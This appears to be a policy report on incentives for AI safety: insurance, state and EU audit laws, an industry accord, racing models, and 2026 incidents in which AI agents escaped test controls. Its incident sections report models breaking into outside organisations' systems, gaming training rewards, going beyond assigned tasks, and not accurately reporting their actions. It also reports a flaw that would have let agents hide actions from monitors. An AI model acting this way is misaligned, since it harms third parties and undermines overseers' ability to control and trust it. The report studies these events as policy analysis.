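Some in the industry want the US government to promise to pay for losses above a certain size. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes introducing such a backstop in stages, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, along with a database of incidents and licensed verifiers. The government similarly agreed to share the risk of terrorism with insurers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. Major construction projects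 stalled because banks would not lend without insurance.

The terrorism programme revived private insurance, but it charges essentially flat rates, and Trout cites evidence that this made insurers less careful than those in comparable foreign programmes. A free backstop for AI would have the same fault as the policy priced by revenue. A backstop could do more good if developers had to pass inspections and pay according to their risk, though governments have found such premiums hard to set. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying another part of the terrorism programme, a yearly exercise that combines war-gaming with insurance underwriting, so that insurers could start estimating their losses from AI disasters before one happens.

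The venture capitalist David Sacks, who serves on a White House task force on AI, wants to use insurance that developers already have. Leading developers have signed a voluntary agreement on internal safety controls. Sacks suggested that if someone reported a safety problem under that agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's directors against lawsuits. The risk of losing this cover would give directors a strong reason to fix safety problems, but also a reason to prevent anyone from reporting them.

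## Audit and certification laws

Courts and insurers attach a financial cost to harm only when somebody can claim for it. Legislators can act earlier, by telling developers what safety work to do and checking that they do it. A law can give a developer a private reason to do work that mostly benefits other people by fining it for skipping the work, making its rivals do the same, or letting an outsider verify the work so that customers can see it and pay for it. The European Union, New York, Illinois and California have all passed such laws since 2024, but the laws combine these methods very differently.

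| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Gain from complying | Risk from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | Anyone offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Access to the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
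| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework and incident reports | Access to the state's market | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | The same, plus a published audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
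| California SB 813, from January 2027 | Auditors who want a state designation | Proof of expertise and independence | For auditors, the designation; for developers, a more credible audit | Loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405, with registration from January 2029 | Anyone auditing AI systems for compliance with state law | Registration, independence and ten years of records | The right to sell audits | Removal from the registry |

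### Fines and the chance of detection

The EU has by far the largest fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules on general-purpose models. Extra duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The size of a fine need not depend on whether the people in danger are the provider's customers, so it can reflect harms that customers would never pay to prevent.

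Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover (total sales) of $20 billion. The maximum fine is 3% of that, or $600 million. Complying would require a safeguard that costs $200 million. If the Commission has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, the expected fine is

*0.5 × $600 million = $300 million*

and the safeguard pays for itself. If the chance is only 10%, the expected fine is $60 million, and a developer that cared only about money would take the risk. The safeguard pays when

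*chance of detection × fine > cost of the safeguard*

which in this case means a chance above one in three. This assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum. If it usually imposed a third of that, even certain detection would only just cover the cost.

Legislators could make up for poor detection with larger fines. If skipping the safeguard does $500 million of expected harm to other people, and the Commission catches one breach in ten, the fine would have to be $5 billion for the developer's expected penalty to equal the harm. That is a quarter of the developer's turnover, far above the 3% limit. The Commission can also have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, which might cost the developer more than any fine.

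Illinois has the opposite combination. Its yearly audits should make breaches easier to detect, but the fines are tiny. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. Even if the state caught every breach, a $1 million fine could not by itself justify a safeguard that cost more than $1 million. The same audits could matter much more alongside European fines. In the example above, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would add $240 million to the expected fine.

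### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The Act defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable ways a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

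The audit works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects its unreleased models from theft.
2. Each year it hires an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
3. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can make it read them on the premises and forbid it to take notes.
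4. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit of frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, makes large developers publish a similar framework. An earlier draft would also have made them hire an auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that regulation may now be moving from disclosure to verification.

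Critics worry that audits become box-ticking, and the Illinois law is vulnerable to this because the developer writes its own framework. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its promises, and need not judge whether they were good enough. The state can also fine a developer for breaking its framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. The law's defenders can reply that anyone can read a published framework and criticise a weak one, and that the auditor must look at how the company works in practice, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority.

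A stronger audit would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require licensed auditors to do this twice a year, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026.

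### A minimum standard for rivals

A developer may hold back on safety because it fears losing ground to competitors. A law that binds its competitors too can change this, as the earlier example of five developers shows. With a private benefit of 5 and a public benefit of 1 per unit, each developer supplies 6 units of safety effort, although 10 would be best for the group. Suppose a law now requires 10 units from every developer it covers:

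| Developers covered | Net gain of each covered developer | Net gain of each other developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42 |
| 1 | 34 | 46 |
| 3 | 42 | 54 |
| 4 | 46 | 58 |
| All 5 | 50 | – |

A developer that met the higher standard alone would lose 8, but each gains 8 if the law covers all five. Self-interested developers could therefore support a law requiring work that none of them would do voluntarily, though each would gain more if the law covered only the other four. In this example, the covered developers are better off only if the law covers at least four of the five.

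A large developer cannot easily escape the American laws by moving. Illinois's law covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so avoiding all three would mean giving up a great deal of business. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three states' laws "essentially a national framework". But Illinois's audits and most of its other duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, and foreign developers that do no business in these states escape the laws altogether.

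A minimum standard would do harm if it mainly required work with large capability spillovers. These laws mostly require risk assessments, security measures and incident reports. Blomquist and colleagues thought that testing protocols and incident response plans could be separated from capability research, so the danger seems small.

### Why some developers supported the Illinois law

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed SB 315. The example of the five developers offers one explanation, but others are less flattering. Both companies already published safety frameworks, so much of the law would require few changes from them and more from rivals that had done less. The fines are also too small to worry either company. A company that expects regulation anyway may also prefer a mild law to whatever legislators might pass after a disaster.

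Anthropic has asked for much more than Illinois requires. In 2024 it wanted industry, government and academia to develop third-party testing gradually. In June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared this with how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aeroplanes, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

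Such a rule could cost Anthropic months of sales, so Anthropic probably doesn't support SB 315 only because the bill is cheap to comply with. But Anthropic risks little by calling for a strict rule until it becomes law, and it might expect to pass the tests more easily than its competitors.

### Verification as a signal

Verification can help when customers would pay for safety but can't see it. In an earlier example, a safer model cost the developer $5 more per customer and saved each customer $8 in accidents. Now suppose that an auditor will certify safe models for a fee of $1 per customer, and that customers pay $8 more for a certified model. The developer makes

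*8 − 5 − 1 = $2*

per customer, so the safety work pays.

This depends on the auditor catching unsafe models. A developer that skips the safety work saves $5 and may get the certificate anyway. If an unsafe model passes with probability *r*, the developer expects to make

*8r − 1*

which is more than $2 whenever *r* is above 0.375. The audit must therefore fail at least 62.5% of unsafe models, or developers will find it more profitable to cheat. Customers would eventually notice and stop paying extra for the certificate.

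Even a perfect certificate does little for third parties, because self-interested customers won't pay extra to protect strangers. Illinois's audits concern catastrophes that would mostly harm people other than the buyer, so buyers may pay little for a good audit result. California's new laws are better suited to certification because they cover AI systems in general, including many whose failures would hurt the customer.

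### What California signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose signed text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show their expertise, methods and independence. They may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the results. The law does not require anyone to undergo an audit, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as a voluntary, flexible framework.

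From January 2029, the signed version of AB 1405 bars anyone from selling an audit of compliance with California law without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not check their own work, and their reports must describe any deficiencies, what they did not examine and any important gaps in their access. But the auditor gives the report to the company that hired it, and the law does not require the company to publish it. A developer can therefore keep a bad report private, and customers who see no report can't tell whether the audit went badly or never took place. Large customers can get around this by refusing to buy unless they see a report.

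Legislators also removed a provision from SB 813 that would have rewarded developers for exceeding the legal minimum. The July 2026 version would have created a commission to publish two standards, one for minimum compliance and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said this would give better developers "a credible way to show it". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to oversee standards for every industry that uses AI. The signed law includes neither the commission nor the advanced standard, so auditors can still devise their own grades but cannot base them on a state standard for exceeding the minimum.

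### Does certification protect a developer in court?

The earliest version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have given developers of certified systems immunity from civil claims for harm those systems caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill instead required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

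The signed law has neither protection. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury a good audit and may still be found liable, and the victim might use a critical audit as evidence against the developer. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

Immunity would have been a much stronger incentive to get certified, but it could have reduced safety. In the earlier chatbot example, a developer that is liable for all the harm does two units of testing. If a certificate required only one unit and came with immunity, the developer would stop at one. Expected harm would then be $60 million instead of $40 million, and the victims would bear it.

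The Illinois law does not protect developers from lawsuits either. It gives victims no new right to sue, but leaves their existing rights alone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

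The accord has no fines, so the expected fine is zero however good the auditors are. It covers several leading developers, which could make it easier for each to accept the extra work, but any developer that falls behind can stop complying. The outside auditors are the most promising part, especially if their findings become public and customers can compare them.

A public promise carries some legal risk. Eight states are suing OpenAI for allegedly making false claims about safety. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord but secretly ignored it might face similar suits.

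### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Illinois and California both bar developers from paying an auditor more for a good result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor that writes harsh reports may not be hired again. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this problem among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully than auditors the factories chose and paid themselves, and the factories they audited polluted less.

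Neither state has adopted random assignment or central payment for AI audits. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer for money. Such funding would probably do more for their independence than another conflict-of-interest rule.

Capture is a related danger, in which regulators or auditors come to serve the industry they oversee. SB 813's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology but may prefer standards that their employers already meet. Auditors may hope for a job with the company they are auditing. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job, but the signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. It does protect auditors' employees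 who report misconduct to the state.

There may also be too few competent auditors. The Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and two other groups called the field "virtually non-existent" when they opposed AB 1405. That is a fair reason to set standards for auditors before requiring audits, but the states have not coordinated their dates. Illinois requires its first audits from January 2028, a year before California's registry must open.

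### Smaller firms and conflicting state rules

The fixed costs of compliance burden smaller companies most. A $2 million audit, for example, would equal 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, but only about 0.003% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Illinois reduces this burden by requiring audits only of developers above the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the Act's million-dollar fines apply only to large developers.

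TechNet's main objection to SB 813 was that California, Ohio and Connecticut were developing different systems, which might impose conflicting requirements on the same company. California has partly addressed this objection by telling its agency to follow existing standards where practicable and accept audits done for similar rules elsewhere. One national standard would be easier, as supporters of the state laws often say. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

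### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. A president's order cannot repeal state laws, so they stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Pre-emption would affect New York and Illinois more than it would affect California's SB 813, which requires nothing of developers.

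Illinois lets a developer meet the state's requirements by following federal rules that the state has approved, but those rules must include independent audits at least as strict as its own. The White House accord presumably wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary. This provision would not protect the Illinois audits if Congress banned state rules outright. Congress could end the audits before the first one takes place, even without replacing them.

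## The agent break-ins and training pauses of 2026

None of the American audit laws had taken effect by the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work, and did so again in the autumn. They largely chose what to pause and for how long, so their responses are a good test of how much caution developers supply for their own reasons.

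### The break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They obtained some private data and credentials. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI platform.

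OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, with the earliest break-in in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that in the most serious case the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another case, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

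KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The known victims were mostly third parties.

### What the developers stopped

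OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table adds their later decisions and a freeze at Anthropic that came before the disclosures. A training environment here is a set of tasks that a model practises on during reinforcement learning.

| Developer | What it stopped | When | What followed |
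|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its main training environments | April, for about a month | It restored faulty environments once it had fixed them |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | Smaller runs resumed first, the largest on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | From 23 July | Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, external ones after several weeks |
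| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | Work resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | 28 September | OpenAI said other models would follow soon |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | November | Postponed to January at the earliest |

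OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it shelved. On 7 August it said that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, a capability its safety rules call "Critical". By 1 September it had confirmed that Astra could, but *Path to Astra* (2026) judged the new safeguards good enough to release the model, and OpenAI did so that month.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its test systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

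### Reasons for stopping

The evidence is strongest for a private motive, the security of the developer's own systems. In July the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an alert about OpenAI's own credentials set off the investigation. During the pause the company isolated its test systems better and monitored more of them. These changes also protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have wanted much of this work for its own security alone.

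Anthropic's delay in November had a similar private benefit. The company wanted more time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Criminals could use a stolen model against anyone, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable secret. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

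Customers seem to have mattered most in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, where paying users would have been the first to encounter these faults. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CNBC that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

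Safety standards had been lower for models that customers never saw. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in. A developer has to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, but it can still monitor the test.

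Neither company's posts about the incidents mention a fear of lawsuits, though a company with that fear would be unlikely to say so. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, four days before it told the victims. Liability would have given it a reason to stop quickly, since a court would probably have judged any later break-in much more harshly. A wish to prevent further harm would also explain the decision.

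The evidence about regulators is limited. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Some companies may show restraint to avoid stricter rules, but that doesn't explain Anthropic's delay well, because Dario Amodei repeated his call for mandatory testing in the essay announcing the delay.

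Staff at both companies signed a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter and Gao's comment show that some employees wanted more caution, but not that employees caused any of the pauses. Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to stop training.

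Concern for the public is the hardest motive to separate from the others. The November delay is perhaps the best evidence of such concern. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause, so it was under no promise to stop. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus as a business risk. The article accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since false statements to investors carry legal penalties. It is more sceptical about why Anthropic presented the delay as safety leadership 11 days after its shares began trading.

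### What stopping cost

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and this extra computing is still needed after a pause ends.

The main harm to Anthropic from the November delay is probably lost time. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's expensive computers need not sit idle, since smaller research projects are continuing (Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*).

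Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The shares rose 15.9%, but Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

The April freeze may have been worthwhile for the public. Anthropic's staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating. To test the effects of such flaws, the company later trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test system and attacked other organisations to get a higher score. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models behaved much better.

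Anthropic ran this experiment itself, and it admits that some flawed environments got through its checks and may have contributed to the real incidents. The freeze probably had a private benefit too, because customers who pay for finished work don't want a model that has learned to fake finishing it.

### Releasing a model to a few users first

A developer can also release a model to selected users before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. By June it had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people working on defence.

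Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, treat Project Glasswing as an example of beta testing, in which a developer learns about a product's risks from a limited number of users. In their economic model, the chance that a test produces useful information is

*(m / κ)^α*

where *m* is the number of testers, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α, which is less than 1, determines how quickly the chance rises. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test with 100 people has a 10% chance of success, and one with 2,500 people has a 50% chance.

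A developer's incentive to test depends on who would suffer the harm. Suppose an AI system is worth $10 a year to each user but has a 50% chance of doing $30 of harm a year per user. The expected harm is $15 per user, so releasing it to everyone untested would be a mistake. If the harm falls on users who know the odds, nobody will buy the system until the developer has tested it. But if it falls on strangers, users will pay $10 straight away, and a developer interested only in profit will skip the test.

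Making the developer pay for the harm would not be enough if the developer were too optimistic about the risk. A developer that put the chance of harm at 10% would expect to pay only $3 per user, and would still release the system to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want a regulator to decide whether a system needs a limited test before full release, and then to use the results to approve or withdraw it.

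Releasing a model cautiously can also give its developer commercial information. OpenAI expected Astra's safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them. Early users can show a developer where its safeguards fail, where they annoy customers, and probably which features people would pay for. The developer therefore has a private reason to release a model in stages. But it also has a reason to choose testers who resemble its best customers rather than people likely to discover harm to third parties.

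The economic model assumes that harm to outsiders grows with the number of users, which implies that a system with no users does them no harm. This is an important gap, because the AI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for OpenAI's internal use only. A regulator that stepped in only at release would have been too late.

### What the pauses left out

Most of the pauses applied to future products, while current ones stayed on sale. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued work on customer products and some other research. OpenAI introduced two other GPT-6 models in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers still had new models to buy. Anthropic released new versions of its models in September and November, though it held back some advanced models that did not meet its standards.

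Outsiders can't easily check a pause either. Anthropic set the original date for its next training run, and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI let two independent organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. The two organisations found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by late October.

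### Would they have stopped if nobody had noticed?

Anthropic stopped some work before any outsider complained. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos because the model had started gaming its rewards, and the April freeze also came before any of the public disclosures. Developers evidently interrupt their work when they see a problem in a model they hope to sell.

They were slower to notice harm to other people. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI might well have caught the agents even without that announcement, because they were attacking its own network, but it could have taken longer to learn whom else they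 had harmed.

Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after the earliest of its own incidents. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. According to KTVU, Google disclosed its break-ins four months after they happened, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. This timing does not show when Google first knew about them.

A developer might not monitor its tests even when monitoring would benefit society. Suppose it spends $100 million on computing for tests, and monitoring them would cost another $20 million. Without monitoring, there is a 50% chance of a break-in that does $60 million of damage to outsiders. Monitoring would prevent $30 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs. But if victims can trace only one break-in in five to the developer, it expects to pay just $6 million in damages, which is less than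 the cost of monitoring.

Now suppose the same break-in would also do $40 million of damage to the developer's own systems. The developer's expected loss rises to $26 million, so it buys the monitoring. Outsiders get the same protection, but only because the developer was also at risk.

Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. But OpenAI's disclosure, though it somewhat damaged the company's own reputation, made other people safer because it led Anthropic to search its records and warn organisations that would otherwise not have known about the break-ins.

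## Racing as a public bad

A developer that hurries keeps most of the gains, such as customers, investment and staff, while everyone bears the extra risk of an accident. If it pauses alone, its rivals have time to overtake it. Earlier access to AI also has benefits, so speed is a public bad only when the added risk outweighs those benefits.

In a hypothetical market with five developers, each could skip three months of testing. Skipping it would take $2 billion of business from the other four, or $500 million from each. It would also make an accident more likely, at an expected cost of $500 million to each of the five developers and $5 billion to everyone else. Whatever the others do, a developer gains $1.5 billion by skipping the tests. But if all five skip them, nobody gains business on balance. Each developer is then $2.5 billion worse off than if all had kept testing, and everyone else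 loses $25 billion.

### A race where precautions cost time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow a team down.
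4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams have similar abilities, so cutting corners on safety can easily decide the race.

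In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

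*se/µ = 1/n*, so *s = µ/(en)*

If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and would double its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. But neither team will stay at full safety, because each gains by being slightly less safe than a perfectly safe rival.

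Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

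Less enmity makes every version of the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

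Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. AI developers can't return to ignorance, because public benchmarks show them roughly how capable their rivals are. The result may also be weaker in a real race, where the team that is slightly ahead doesn't always win.

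The model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. This assumption is too pessimistic for work like training from human feedback, which made OpenAI's models both better behaved and easier to sell. It fits safeguards against biological weapons better, because they take time to build and few customers will pay for them.

### When the state that is behind gambles

Countries can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds this choice to a model of two states competing for a military or political advantage. Each state moves at random through three levels of knowledge. At the highest level, it can use the technology safely. Until then, it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race, but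 also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

Winning costs a state nothing, losing costs it *e* and a disaster costs it 1. Since *e* is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. But the state that is behind may still gamble, as a simplified example shows. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it uses its crude technology now, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing anyway. With *e* = 0.6, its expected cost from gambling is

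*0.11 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.53*

which is better than a certain loss of 0.6. With *e* = 0.3, gambling costs 0.32 and waiting costs 0.3, so it waits. It also waits if it is too far behind to have much hope. If its chance of winning falls to 4% while the risk of disaster stays at 11%, gambling costs 0.62 even when *e* is 0.6.

Closer competition can make a race either safer or more dangerous. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, catching up lowers the risk, because the laggard can then compete using technology it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the technology until it catches up, so a closer race is riskier. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous case to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by taking a short cut. The leader may also hurry, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

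In the earlier model, a leader with a large, visible lead can always be careful and still win. The models differ mainly because Stafford and colleagues give the weaker side some chance of winning however far behind it is.

Dario Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If so, China is probably a capable laggard, and whether it would gamble depends on how bad its government thinks losing would be. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore reduce the risk in some circumstances and increase it in others. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may be a better policy, because in their model greater enmity never makes the race safer.

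Rivals might also make a bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each side can have its own reasons to keep the pact, so no outside body has to enforce it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between them falls within a certain range.

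### Safety advances that speed up the race

If a technology becomes safer, people may use it more boldly. Economists call this risk compensation, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues it can outweigh the benefit of the safety advance.

In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state is ahead. The outcome depends on the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it uses the most powerful version of the technology it can build. If this chance is above about 20%, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If it is below about 17%, both use their most powerful version immediately.

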